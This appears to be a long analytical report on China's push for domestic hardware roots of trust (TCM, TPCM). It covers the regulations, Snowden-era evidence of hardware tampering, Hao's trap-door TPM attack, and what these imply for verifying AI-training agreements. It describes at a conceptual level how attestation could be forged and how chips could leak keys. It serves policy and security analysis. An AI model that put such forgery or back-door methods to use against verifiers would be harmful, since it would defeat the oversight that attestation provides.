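# Why China demands its own hardware roots of trust: security, industrial policy or state access, and what each motive implies for AI verification talks

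## What a root of trust does and what China requires

A hardware root of trust is the component of a computer, usually a chip or part of a chip, that must work correctly for every other security check on the machine to be reliable. It lets the owner detect tampering with the software and prove the machine's state to an outsider. If it doesn't work properly, the checks that depend on it may still appear to succeed. Many personal computers and servers carry a security chip that follows the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) specification, which was written by an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, and is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889. China has developed its own counterparts. It requires or favours domestic cryptography and domestic trusted-computing chips in many government and infrastructure systems, and observers disagree about why.

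### How a machine proves what it is running

A computer starts in stages. A small program in its firmware runs first and loads a larger one, which loads a boot loader, which loads the core of the operating system. An attacker who alters an early stage can hide from everything that loads later, including antivirus software, because the later programs reach the hardware only through the earlier ones.

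Measured boot leaves a record of each stage that the attacker cannot erase. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The smallest change to the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. In a machine with a TPM the sequence runs like this:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a piece of code that ordinary software cannot change. This code hashes the main firmware (the BIOS), sends the fingerprint to the security chip, and only then starts the firmware.
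2. The firmware hashes the boot loader, sends that fingerprint to the chip, and starts the boot loader.
3. The boot loader does the same for the core of the operating system and the files it needs at start-up.

The chip keeps the results in registers that software cannot overwrite, only extend by the rule $r_{new} = H(r_{old} \,\|\, m)$, where $H$ is the hash function, $m$ is the fingerprint of the next component and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. With a starting value of zero, three stages give $H(H(H(0 \,\|\, m_1) \,\|\, m_2) \,\|\, m_3)$. If someone has replaced the boot loader, $m_2$ changes and so does the final value, and no later program can restore the value the register should have had. Measured boot records the bad boot loader's fingerprint before that code gets control, but does not stop it from running.

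The chip also stores private keys, which it uses internally, giving out only the results. It can tie a key to the register values, so that it releases the key to an encrypted disk only if the machine has booted the expected software.

Attestation makes the record useful to a stranger. The stranger, whom engineers call the verifier, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with its register values, using a private key that stays inside it, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the register values with those that known software would produce. If they match, the machine booted that software. (What happened after start-up is another matter, unless measurement continues while the machine runs.)

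A signature shows only that the signer holds a certain key. The verifier also has to know that the key is in a real chip and not in a program that imitates one. Each TPM is therefore made with an endorsement key, and the maker signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. In practice, the chip signs its reports with a different key to protect the owner's privacy. A certificate authority vouches for that key after checking the endorsement key, so the verifier still depends on the maker to identify genuine chips.

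The verifier depends on the maker's honesty and on the restraint of any government with power over the maker. A government that obtains the key with which the maker signs certificates can certify a key held in an ordinary program, and that program can sign any register values. A machine running forbidden software could then report the approved configuration with a valid signature. The government could achieve the same result through the chip's design, with a hidden command that releases private keys or a random-number generator whose output it can predict. It could also wait until inspectors had examined the chip and then ship a firmware update that changes what the chip signs. The machine's owner is at risk too, because anyone who can extract the keys can also read the disks they protect.

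### Five layers of control

A state worried about this can insist on owning several things, and the term "Chinese root of trust" may refer to any of them.

- Algorithms are the ciphers, hashes and signature schemes the chip computes. China's are the SM algorithms, and Li and Liu (2015), in *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China*, list the main ones with their Western competitors: SM2 for signatures and key exchange (against ECDSA P-256), the hash function SM3 (against SHA-256) and the cipher SM4 (against AES-128). A hidden weakness in an algorithm would let its author forge signatures or read secrets, but because the Chinese state publishes all three, outsiders can search them for flaws and build them into their own chips. The Trusted Computing Group adopted them in version 2.0 of the TPM.
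- Keys and certificates decide who can vouch for a chip as genuine, and who could vouch for a fake.
- Chip design covers the circuits and the permanent code. A back door at this layer is hard to find from outside.
- Manufacture matters because a factory can alter a sound design, or copy keys as it loads them into the chips.
- Firmware updates give whoever signs them the power to change the chip's behaviour after everyone has inspected it.

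A root of trust counts as indigenous if any of these layers is under Chinese control, so the term is nearly useless unless the speaker specifies which ones. For example, if a European company's TPM runs SM2, SM3 and SM4, only its algorithms are Chinese.

### The TPM, the TCM and the TPCM

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) records measurements and signs reports, but it relies on the main processor's software to send it the measurements. The Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) does the same work with Chinese algorithms and a two-certificate structure. The Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM) starts before the main processor, itself checks the firmware, and can stop the machine.

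The step from TCM to TPCM is much the larger one. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) argue for it in *The Strategy of TC 3.0*. They say the TPM generation left security out of the computer's basic architecture, so it could record an attack but hardly prevent one. They propose a trusted component that runs alongside the computing part and controls it, and they report that such products already protected the national grid's power dispatch system. The contrast with the West is slightly overstated, since ordinary PCs can also block unsigned software through a feature called secure boot, although the main processor's own firmware usually does the blocking.

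Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes one implementation. In the company's Kunpeng servers, the TPCM sits in the baseboard management controller, a small auxiliary computer that handles power and remote administration and starts before anything else. The controller holds the code that begins the measurement, a separate TCM chip supplies the cryptography, and the BIOS and boot loader are checked before the main processor may execute anything. Measurement continues after startup. If a program breaks the policy, the TPCM can end the process, switch off processor cores, block a software module from loading or force a reboot. Huawei claims that this closes a gap of hundreds of milliseconds between the controller's start and the processor's. Huawei is describing its own product, so its assurance that nobody can bypass the check warrants skepticism.

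According to *Trusted Platform Control Module*, in the documentation of Huawei's open-source operating system project openEuler, the TPCM has its own processor, memory and firmware. It connects to a "trusted management center", software from an outside vendor that issues the security policies and the reference values against which the TPCM compares its measurements. Whoever runs that centre decides which software counts as healthy. Someone who controls a TPCM may be able to halt the machine, in addition to falsifying reports about it as they could with a TPM.

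### Who makes the rules

The State Cryptography Administration, which older documents call the Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration (OSCCA), examines algorithms and licenses testing laboratories. *The Encryption Debate in China* (Laskai and Segal, 2019) places it under both the Communist Party's General Office and the State Council, China's cabinet. The Ministry of Public Security runs the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), which grades computer systems from one to five by the harm their failure would do. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, conducts security reviews of network products. A technical committee, TC260, produces national cybersecurity standards. The Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology write the terms for government purchases of computers.

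All of them work within the three classes of cryptography set out in 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国密码法* (2019), the Cryptography Law. "Core" and "ordinary" cryptography protect state secrets and are themselves secret. "Commercial" cryptography protects everything else, including the systems of banks, hospitals and power companies. Most of the public rules concern this commercial class.

### What the rules have covered since 1999

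The earliest scheme was the broadest. In 1999 the State Council's Directive No. 273 required OSCCA's approval for every encryption product and in effect banned foreign ones. Within months officials narrowed it to products whose core function was encryption, which still included security chips. Laskai and Segal recount that OSCCA fined Hewlett-Packard in 2005 for selling laptops with an unapproved security chip, and in 2015 Li and Liu still listed TPM chips among the products that needed certification. To get certified, a maker had to show that it could design the product and had a facility to manufacture it, and had to use Chinese algorithms. Other hardware had to contain a certified chip; running the published algorithms in software on a general-purpose chip did not qualify.

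China has since removed many of these controls. In 2017 the State Council abolished the approvals required to produce and sell commercial cryptography and those required for foreign-invested firms to use foreign products, according to *企业数字化转型过程中涉及境外商用密码产品的合规之道*, a note by King & Wood Mallesons lawyers 傅, 周 and 谭. *The Encryption Debate in China* (Laskai and Segal, 2021), an update of an earlier paper, describes the Cryptography Law as a further and unexpected opening to foreign encryption products. The remaining requirements depend on the buyer.

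Operators of critical information infrastructure, the systems that Chinese law subjects to stricter procurement and security review, carry the heaviest duties. Since 1 August 2025, 国家密码管理局's *关键信息基础设施商用密码使用管理规定* (2025), issued jointly by the State Cryptography Administration, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, has governed their use of commercial cryptography. Article 9 allows them only products and services that have passed testing and certification, and only algorithms, protocols and key-management mechanisms that the State Cryptography Administration has examined and approved. A purchase that may affect national security also needs a cybersecurity review. Operators must assess their cryptography, or hire a licensed laboratory to do so, before a system goes live and at least once a year afterwards. An operator that uses products that skipped or failed the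 security review faces a fine of one to ten times the purchase price.

Much of this repeats 国务院's *商用密码管理条例* (2023), the Commercial Cryptography Regulations, which revised the 1999 directive. The regulations extend well beyond critical infrastructure. Article 41 requires network operators generally to follow the MLPS requirements for commercial cryptography, which the State Cryptography Administration sets for each grade. The rules for the assessments, 国家密码管理局's *商用密码应用安全性评估管理办法* (2023), require every operator whose system must by law use commercial cryptography to assess it regularly.

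Neither the regulations nor the 2025 rules address the nationality of a chip's maker, the place of manufacture or the signing of firmware updates. Some clauses favour foreign suppliers. The regulations forbid officials to force the transfer of cryptographic technology or to demand source code. Laskai and Segal had listed demanding source code among OSCCA's powers in 2019. The 2025 rules also forbid inspectors to prescribe a brand. A foreign chip could therefore qualify on paper, but in practice the algorithms are an obstacle. 傅 and colleagues warn that most foreign products do not follow the Chinese standards and may fail for that reason, both in critical infrastructure and in networks at MLPS level three or above.

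The MLPS, which the Ministry of Public Security released in 2007, went further. According to Laskai and Segal, operators at level three and above had to use Chinese technology for their core systems as well as Chinese algorithms. Those levels covered much of banking, communications, healthcare and education. The Information Technology Industry Council, an American industry group, estimated that these requirements applied to $35 to $40 billion of the nearly $60 billion that China's companies and public bodies spent on information technology in 2010. Enforcement was uneven. By 2019 the ministry was revising the scheme, as "MLPS 2.0", to align it with the rules for critical infrastructure.

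Under 财政部、工业和信息化部's *关于印发《台式计算机政府采购需求标准（2023 年版）》的通知* (2024), Party and government bodies from township level upwards must specify desktop computers whose processor and operating system pass a "safe and reliable" evaluation; other public buyers may omit this requirement. 财政部、工业和信息化部 apply the same wording to servers. The requirement covers the main processor, so it affects chip design in a way the cryptography rules do not. Local buyers can be stricter. *采购需求*, the specification for a Beijing tender for 51 video-surveillance servers, eight of them with graphics processors for AI image analysis, cites the server notice and also excludes imported products.

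Ordinary commercial buyers have more choice. Lenovo's *Enable TPM*, a page from a server manual, says the built-in TPM is not available to customers in mainland China, but they may install either a TCM or a TPM on an adapter card.

### Standards that are voluntary on paper

Most of the technical specifications for trusted computing are recommended national standards (numbered GB/T) rather than mandatory ones (numbered GB), which TC260 has no authority to issue. *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that recommended standards can still become binding in practice when a state buyer writes them into a tender, a regulation refers to them, or customers refuse to buy without the certificate. The brief also reports that a working group with foreign members voted down an initiative on interoperability between the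 TPM and its Chinese versions, and that TC260 then took up the issue in its encryption group, which admits no foreigners.

TC260's secretariat announced a revision of the server standard, GB/T 36639, on 15 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for the revision of recommended national standard* (2025). The draft was open for comment from 11 February to 12 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on draft revised national standard* (2026) lists no later step. The revised text will matter most if procurement rules or the MLPS cite it.

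The table below lists the main rules in order. It also includes a notice on the sale of security products, 国家互联网信息办公室's *关于调整网络安全专用产品安全管理有关事项的公告* (2023). The Chinese texts do not group their requirements by layer, so the layer column is an interpretation.

| Date | Rule | Whom it binds | Layers | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Directive No. 273 | Makers, sellers and users of encryption products; from 2000 only those with encryption as core function | Algorithms, design, manufacture | Mandatory; main approvals ended in 2017 | Laskai and Segal; Li and Liu |
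| 2007 | MLPS | Operators at level three and above | Algorithms; design of core systems | Mandatory; under revision in 2019 | Laskai and Segal |
| 2012 | GM/T 0011, trusted-computing functions and interfaces | Nobody directly; makers who seek certification | Algorithms, parts of design | Recommended | Li and Liu |
| 2017 | Cybersecurity Law | Operators of critical infrastructure | Whole products, through official approval | Mandatory | Laskai and Segal |
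| January 2020 | Cryptography Law | Holders of state secrets; lighter duties for commercial use | Whole cryptographic systems, for state secrets | Mandatory | 全国人民代表大会常务委员会 |
| July 2023 | Revised Commercial Cryptography Regulations | Operators of critical infrastructure; network operators by MLPS grade | Algorithms, key management | Mandatory | 国务院 |
| July 2023 | Notice on cybersecurity products | Sellers of products in an official catalogue | Whole products, through testing | Mandatory | 国家互联网信息办公室 |
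| 2023 edition | Procurement standards for desktops and servers | Party and government bodies from township level up | Design of the main processor | Mandatory for them, optional for other public buyers | 财政部、工业和信息化部 |
| August 2025 | Rules on cryptography in critical infrastructure | Operators of critical infrastructure | Algorithms, key management | Mandatory | 国家密码管理局 |
| July 2025 onwards | Revision of GB/T 36639 | Nobody directly | Design of the server's trusted platform | Recommended; in draft | Digital Policy Alert |

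China's binding cryptography rules mainly cover algorithms and key management. Pressure for Chinese control of the hardware comes mainly from procurement. The TPCM, the most ambitious Chinese design, spreads through recommended standards and the choices of large buyers.

### Four explanations, and why AI brings them up

One explanation for why China wants its own roots of trust is that it fears foreign intelligence services can access foreign chips. Another is that the rules exist to win sales and royalties for Chinese companies. A darker explanation is that the Chinese state wants data to stay where its own police and security services can access it. Some analysts think these aims are so intertwined, in the same agencies and often in the same clause, that no one can separate them.

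China's reason for the rule matters a good deal for an AI agreement, though it may hardly matter to a company selling servers, which must comply either way. Suppose China and the United States agreed to limit the training of very large AI models and wanted to verify each other's compliance. One proposal is to use verification hardware, meaning chips or devices that would let the parties check how computing power is used. This hardware would have to provide attestation between adversaries by sending signed reports from a data centre in one country to inspectors in the other. The inspectors need to know that the host cannot forge the reports, and the host needs to know that the device does not leak its secrets or contain a switch that a foreign government can operate.

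If the United States controlled the certificates and firmware, China would have to trust the device without being able to verify it, and the United States would face the same problem if China controlled them. Any workable design has to divide the five layers between the two sides or open some of them to joint inspection. Which layers China would share depends on why it wants to control them. A government that fears back doors has reason to welcome a chip that both sides can take apart, but one that wants to be able to obtain every key used on its territory has reason to refuse it.

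## The case that the aim is protection from foreign espionage

Chinese engineers were asking for a domestic root of trust well before 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked many of its secret documents to journalists. One of the most prominent is Shen Changxiang, a champion of the TPCM. According to MacSurfer's *Daily Report*, which summarises reporting by the journalist Paul Mozur, he once supervised the cybersecurity of China's strategic missile arsenal and led computer security research for the navy, and he has warned of the dangers of relying on American technology. His missile work would have required him to plan for the possibility that a supplier's government could become an enemy.

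Shen and colleagues argue that most ordinary security products run on top of a computer's operating platform, so anyone who controls the platform can get around them. They want protection to start lower down, with the TPCM, and compare this to an immune system, which recognises the body's own cells and attacks the rest. The threats they count are mostly everyday ones. In 2015 China's emergency response centre found more than 105,000 terminals controlling Trojans and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and nearly 1.48 million malicious programs, 55.3% more than the year before. The paper doesn't mention Snowden or name any foreign government.

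A defence against botnets needs a well-built chip, but that chip could come from any country. Insisting on a Chinese one makes sense as a security measure only if the supplier, or the supplier's government, is among the possible attackers.

Other Chinese experts have warned about foreign access to Chinese data. BetaNews' *China brands Windows 8 a threat to its national security* (2014) reports that, during that year's dispute over Windows 8, Fudan University professor Yang Min complained on state television that Microsoft would no longer show the Chinese government its source code, while the system's security design gave Microsoft better access to users' data. CCAS's *Windows 8 banned* quotes Ni Guangnan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who drew on the leaks to point out that American technology companies had helped the NSA obtain encrypted data. He added that Russia and Germany were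 already promoting their own operating systems. Both men were talking about software, but their reasoning applies more strongly to security chips, which are even harder for their owners to inspect.

In 2014 President Xi Jinping set up a high-level group on cybersecurity, and Laskai and Segal describe a drive for "secure and controllable" technology under the slogan that without cybersecurity there is no national security. Chinese accusations against American agencies and companies have continued since, although the evidence is hard to assess. iTiger's *Security Expert Exposes Microsoft's Hidden Backdoor Allegedly Monitoring Chinese Users*, an item on an investors' news feed, reports two of them. The first, from China's emergency response team, is that American agencies exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server against Chinese military and aerospace organisations in 2022 and 2023. The second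 is that the NSA sent unknown encrypted data to Windows machines around the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin, perhaps to activate back doors already in them. Only the Harbin claim would implicate Microsoft itself, and the item presents it as a suspicion. Also in 2025, China accused the American chip designer Nvidia over possible back doors in its products.

### What the leaked documents show about hardware

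The leaks revealed specific methods where before there had been only a general suspicion. Some of these methods support the case for a Chinese chip much more than others.

The best-known example is the NSA's interception of hardware shipments. In a June 2010 report, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in his book *No Place to Hide*, an NSA department head described how the agency opened packages of computer equipment bound for other countries, installed surveillance devices and resealed the packages. IT Pro's *NSA intercepted international shipments of computer hardware* quotes his example of a beacon that called back after several months and let the agency explore the surrounding network. This is strong evidence that the practice existed, but the makers may not have known about it, and the example doesn't involve a TPM.

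The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) adds two documents. The first is a 2012 guide to the TAREX programme, whose staff carried out secret field operations, including work to support hardware implants and supply-chain tampering. It lists Beijing, along with sites in South Korea and Germany, as a TAREX location but does not describe what staff did there. According to the second, a 2004 briefing sheet, the NSA worked with particular American companies to modify encryption systems so that it could exploit them, and with some foreign companies to make their products exploitable too. This is the most valuable line in the archive for the Chinese case because it concerns products that their own makers weakened before sale, but it names no company or product.

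In December 2013 *Der Spiegel* published an NSA catalogue of implants, many of which hid in the firmware of servers, routers and firewalls. The catalogue proves that the agency had such tools, but it doesn't show how often the agency used them or that manufacturers helped. Some of the equipment it covered was Huawei's. In March 2014 *Der Spiegel* and the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had also broken into Huawei's own network, partly to learn how to exploit the equipment Huawei sold abroad. This is good evidence of American interest in Chinese hardware, but it does little to show that buying Chinese hardware keeps the NSA out.

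The documents about the TPM itself come from the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, a series of secret conferences sponsored by the CIA. The Intercept (2015) reported that researchers at the 2010 meeting claimed they could extract the keys of BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, which relies on the TPM to protect them. The method seems to have been power analysis, in which an attacker measures the electricity a chip draws while it computes and infers the key from the fluctuations. One file in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's archive, *20150310-Intercept-TCB Jamboree and Apple Vulnerability Targeting (Collection)* (2015), has a title beginning "TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis". The invitation to a later meeting, quoted in Tripwire's *The CIA Spy Campaign Against Apple*, treats the Trusted Computing Group's designs as a threat for the agencies to counter. The security writer Bruce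 Schneier, in *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, found the documents interesting but thought they contained little hard information.

Power analysis is an attack from outside, and if anything it counts against a built-in back door. Researchers who had a master key to every TPM would hardly need to measure its power consumption. (They might not have been told of one, since the agencies keep such things from most of their own staff.)

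Keys are vulnerable at the factory as well. The Intercept also describes how the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, broke into the internal network of Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, and stole encryption keys in bulk. A TPM maker's certificate-signing key would be a similarly valuable target.

The last case is the reported payment to RSA Security, an American company. Its cryptographic library BSAFE, which other firms built into their products, used a random number generator called Dual EC by default. Dual EC depends on two published constants. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret number linking them and used it to predict the generator's future output from a short stretch of past output. In late 2013 Reuters reported that RSA had taken $10 million to put the generator in its software. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *The strange story of “Extended Random”*,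 finds RSA's denial unclear but notes that the choice could have been innocent, since the American standards agency NIST had approved Dual EC. The weakness was in a software library, but a chip's random number generator could have the same flaw.

The table sets these cases against the remedy China prefers. The right-hand column is an inference from how each attack works.

| Disclosure | Where the attack enters | Would a Chinese-controlled root of trust have helped? |
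|---|---|---|
| Interception of shipments | Equipment in transit | Partly; goods made and delivered inside China are harder to intercept, but TAREX had staff in Beijing |
| Companies weakening their own products | Design or firmware | Yes, if both are under Chinese control |
| Catalogue of implants | Firmware of servers and network equipment | Possibly, if the chip checks the firmware before it runs |
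| Break-in at Huawei | The maker's network | No |
| Theft of SIM keys | Keys at the factory | Only if the Chinese maker guards its keys better |
| Power analysis of the TPM | The finished chip | Only if the Chinese chip has better shielding |
| Dual EC in RSA's library | Algorithm | Yes, if the replacement is sound |

So Chinese control helps most where an American company cooperates with its government. It does much less against an agency that breaks in.

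The suspicion isn't unique to China, either. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* concludes from classified documents that the danger of Chinese tampering with hardware supply chains is very real. An excerpt of the article in Slashdot's *The Messy Truth About Infiltrating Computer Supply Chains* mentions supply-chain operations by German and French intelligence, and an American assessment that China was skilled at corrupting low-level software at the factory. A government that knows its own intelligence services can tamper with foreign customers' machines has some reason to expect other governments to do the same.

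### Why testing a chip from outside is not enough

Testing imported chips might not be enough to protect China from espionage. Feng Hao, a computer scientist then at Newcastle University, explained why in *On the Trust of Trusted Computing in the Post-Snowden Age* (2015), which describes a "trap-door attack" on a TPM that encrypts data for its owner.

Suppose the owner hands the chip a message $m$, and the chip encrypts it with a key $k$. An honest chip returns $E_k(m)$. A dishonest chip compresses the message first, which makes it shorter, and fills the space with a copy of the key, encrypted under a second key $k'$ that an intelligence agency holds:

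$$E_k(\text{compress}(m)) \,\|\, E_{k'}(k)$$

The two results have the same length, and good encryption looks like random noise to anyone without the key, so the owner can't tell them apart. When the owner asks for the message back, the dishonest chip ignores the extra block, decrypts the rest, expands it and returns exactly what went in. The usual test of encrypting a file, decrypting it and comparing the result with the original therefore succeeds every time. But an agency that copies the encrypted file as it crosses the internet can open the extra block, take out $k$ and read everything.

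A common key length is 16 bytes, so a 2,048-byte file has to shrink by less than one per cent to make room for a key. The owner could compress files before handing them over, but Hao, Clarke and Zorzo point out in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* that an agency with a slightly better compression method than the public ones could still shrink them by a few more bytes.

An even simpler attack is for the maker to build a chip whose random numbers it can predict. Every key the chip generates comes from those numbers, so the maker could reproduce the keys without hiding anything in the output. In the comments under Schneier's *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* (2013), the security researcher Nicholas Weaver noted that a chip that passes its numbers through a strong cipher will satisfy the standard statistical tests even if there is too little real randomness underneath.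 Another reader suggested looking for a shared pattern in the output of many chips, but noted that a maker could switch the weakness on only in chips sold to China, or turn it on later with an update.

Official certification does not guarantee that a security chip is sound. In 2017 researchers found that a family of chips made by the German company Infineon, including TPMs, generated RSA keys weak enough for an attacker to work out the private key from the public one. The affected products dated back as early as 2012, and some had passed demanding American and international certifications, according to ZDNet's *As devastating as KRACK* (2017). The internet activist John Gilmore (2017) pointed out in *Millions of high-security crypto keys crippled by newly discovered flaw* that anyone who recovered a chip's private key could use it in attestation to sign any statement about the machine. Nobody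 in these accounts suggests that Infineon introduced the flaw on purpose. But if evaluators could miss an accidental flaw for about five years, a deliberate one would have a fair chance of escaping them too.

Hao offers no evidence that any TPM has ever contained a trap door. He treats the RSA payment as a precedent and argues that the method he describes would be much cheaper for an agency than breaking encryption with huge computers. He complains that engineers have only ever trusted a sealed chip completely or distrusted it completely. He proposes "trust-but-verify", in which the owner can check the chip's work without seeing its code.

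Hao and colleagues built a working version of the check using elliptic-curve arithmetic. Multiplying a fixed public point, $G$, by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible.

1. The chip holds a long-term private key $d$ for the owner and publishes $D = dG$.
2. For each encryption it picks a fresh random number $u$, publishes $U = uG$ and computes a shared secret $S = uD$. It derives the encryption key from $S$ and then forgets $u$.
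3. Later the owner may ask for an audit of that particular encryption. The chip recomputes the secret as $S = dU$, which gives the same point because $d(uG) = u(dG)$, and reveals it. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the owner that the chip used the right $d$ without revealing $d$.
4. The owner derives the key from $S$ and checks every byte of the encrypted file. A hidden block would show up as a mismatch.

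An audit exposes the key for one encryption and leaves the others secret. The team put the design on an ordinary smart card, where an audit took nearly 11 seconds. About nine of those seconds went to one multiplication of large numbers, which the card had no hardware for, so a chip with that hardware would be much faster. The team also designed a similar check for deletion, in which the chip signs a statement that it has destroyed a key. If the key turns up again, the owner can publish the key and the signed statement as proof that the chip failed to destroy it.

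The audit has a serious gap, though. If the maker can predict $u$, it can compute $S = uD$ from the public key alone and read the file. The encryption is still well formed, so the audit passes. Hao and colleagues admit that checking a chip's random numbers is "still largely unsolved". They also assume that the trap door is in every chip of a mass-market model, and they exclude attacks on one chosen customer, such as tampering with an intercepted shipment.

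This supports the Chinese position up to a point. If outside tests can't rule out a trap door in a foreign chip, and audits cover only part of what the chip does, then controlling the design and the factory is a reasonable precaution. But a Chinese bank can't test a TCM for a trap door either, so domestic production changes which government could have put one there.

### Germany had similar fears and asked for something else

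Germany is a useful comparison because, if the fear of foreign espionage were only a cover for industrial policy, one would expect it mainly in countries that wanted to replace American chips with their own. In October 2014, Germany submitted comments on the draft that would make TPM 2.0 an international standard, and repeatedly asked for the draft to be withdrawn.

Many of the complaints concern the owner's control. A TPM 2.0 would be switched on when the buyer received the machine, and the buyer couldn't switch it off completely. Some of its several key hierarchies would also be outside the owner's control. In Germany's view, the previous version had guaranteed properties that the new one left to each manufacturer. Germany questioned whether such machines would respect the right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems, which its highest court had recognised in 2008. It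 also warned of government platforms "being under alien control".

"Alien" here seems to mean controlled by someone other than the owner, because elsewhere the same comments use the phrase for appliances controlled in that way. That could include a software company or firmware supplier of any nationality. Foreign espionage was also part of the German discussion. IT Pro's *Windows 8 could be NSA Trojan, German government warns* cites a cryptography expert who told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that one had to assume the NSA could easily compromise computers with the new TPM, and that China could do the same if the chips were made there. The federal information-security agency, the BSI, was milder in a later statement. According to the consultancy Kraft Kennedy, it conceded that the chip makes data safer for people content to leave security to the manufacturer, but doubted that this was good enough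 for government and critical infrastructure.

Germany had its own TPM maker, Infineon, whose affected chips date from at least 2012, so a protectionist explanation of Germany's comments is rather weak. Germany didn't need to block the international standard to give a German company a place in the market, and delay could have hurt Infineon too. Nothing in the comments would have favoured a German supplier over a foreign one, although Infineon would arguably also have done well under the older standard, which Germany wanted to keep.

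Germany's comments therefore make China's fear more credible, since a rich democracy allied to the United States had a version of it, but they give little support to China's remedy. Germany wanted a chip that stayed off until the owner turned it on and that only the owner controlled, with a published security profile against which laboratories could certify products. It didn't ask for German algorithms or a German factory, perhaps because it had less need to as an American ally with a supplier at home.

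### The rules are older than the leaks

The main objection to the espionage explanation is that China wanted its own security chips before the first Snowden stories appeared in June 2013, so the leaks can't have been the original reason. The directive that in effect banned foreign encryption products dates from 1999. Shen was publishing on active defence in 2004 and on home-grown innovation in trusted computing in 2006. State Cryptography Management's *Trusted computing* (2012), a standard for testing whether a TCM responds correctly to commands, took effect on 22 November 2012 and builds on earlier TCM specifications. Its drafters included the chip company Nationz and the computer groups Legend and Tongfang, which had products to sell.

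The usual reply is that the Snowden leaks confirmed an older fear. Laskai and Segal write that they "confirmed what many in China already believed" about dependence on American suppliers, and gave new energy to existing efforts. The leaked documents partly support this. The briefing sheet on companies that weakened their products dates from 2004 and the report on intercepted shipments from 2010, so the danger was real while China was writing its standards, whether or not Chinese officials had proof of it. Germany's worries also predate the leaks. Its government published a position paper on trusted computing in 2004 and formal requirements in 2007 and 2012.

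The reply works, but it means the timing no longer supports the espionage explanation, because an old fear with no starting date can explain a rule from any year. The tightening after 2013 is also weak evidence of motive. Officials who were frightened by the leaks would have pushed harder for domestic technology, but so would officials who wanted to help Chinese companies, because the leaks gave them an excellent argument. Laskai and Segal think that economic aims mostly drove the early rules, and that concern about foreign suppliers grew with the MLPS and especially after the leaks. If they are right, the espionage explanation fits the later rules better than the earlier ones.

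### Is a Chinese chip actually safer?

Another objection is that domestic chips may be less secure than foreign ones, even if the fear of espionage is real. Laskai and Segal suggest that in the early years foreign products may have offered better security because Chinese producers were immature, and that economic goals often overrode the concerns of users and specialised ministries. If the state had cared only about security, it might have bought whichever chips were more secure.

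Because the TPM specification is public and many companies use it, outsiders look for mistakes in it and publish them. *A TPM Diffie-Hellman Oracle* (2013), for example, showed that one command in TPM 2.0 accepted inputs it should have refused. A caller could make the chip apply its private key to numbers the caller chose, which could make the key easier to recover than the designers had expected. The Chinese algorithms and the TCM's commands are also public, but they probably attract fewer foreign researchers. The 2012 standard covers only whether a TCM follows the specification, and its drafters warn that passing the test is no substitute for a security check.

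The best answer to the objection is that the safer chip depends on the attacker. A better-engineered foreign chip is safer against a thief, but a mediocre domestic one may be safer against a foreign government that can give orders to the foreign chip's maker. To attack the domestic chip, that government's agency has to find a flaw, and then find another when the domestic maker repairs the first. Researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government-funded laboratory that worked with the CIA on attacking Apple's products, described this difficulty in the abstract of a talk at the 2011 Jamboree. They complained that American intelligence relied on a very small number of flaws, which Apple eventually patched.

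But that example also weakens the assumption behind the answer, because a government's legal power over a chipmaker doesn't always get it a back door. Apple is an American company, yet American agencies were still attacking its chips from outside, apparently because nobody at Apple had given them the keys. The 2004 briefing sheet shows that some companies cooperated, and the Jamboree papers suggest that others didn't. A Chinese buyer can't tell whether a given chip's maker cooperated.

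Shen's career suggests that he took the quality problem seriously. Mozur reported that Shen, despite his warnings about American technology, had quietly begun helping a little-known Chinese company absorb and build on key technologies licensed from IBM. A security engineer might do this if he thought the foreign design was better and wanted Chinese engineers to understand it well enough to change it, though it could also look like hypocrisy or industrial policy.

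A harder problem for the espionage explanation is that China's cryptography rules don't match the threat very well. The rules are strictest about the use of approved algorithms, but of the cases in the leaks, only Dual EC depended on a suspect algorithm. A foreign-made chip could run SM2 and SM4 correctly and still hide a copy of every key, as Hao described. A government chiefly worried about that would want to know who designed the chip, who made it and who signs its updates, but the 2025 rules for critical infrastructure set no conditions on these beyond a possible security review. The procurement standards for processors and the TPCM come much closer to what the leaks would justify. The espionage explanation is therefore strongest for the hardware that government bodies buy for themselves, and weakest for the rule that a hospital or a power company must use Chinese algorithms.

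## The case that the aim is to build up Chinese industry

Requiring a hospital or a power company to use Chinese algorithms makes more sense if the purpose is to give Chinese suppliers a protected market. American trade officials, foreign business groups and some scholars have made this argument about successive rules since 1999. Many of them accept that China has real security concerns, but object that the rules go well beyond those concerns and that the excess requirements fall mostly on foreign companies.

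Foreign governments have officially made this complaint several times. Qu and Zhou (2025) recount in *Digital Industrial Policy through Data Security?* that the United States, the European Union and Japan criticised China's Cybersecurity Law at the World Trade Organization (WTO) as protectionism disguised as security. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published a long report on how China treats American companies. According to CSIS, the report cites Made in China 2025, a plan for self-sufficiency in high technology, 116 times.

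### How a security rule can protect a market

In 2010, a European company trying to sell security chips for a Chinese bank's servers would have faced Chinese competitors who had some advantage at every stage, from designing the chip to selling it.

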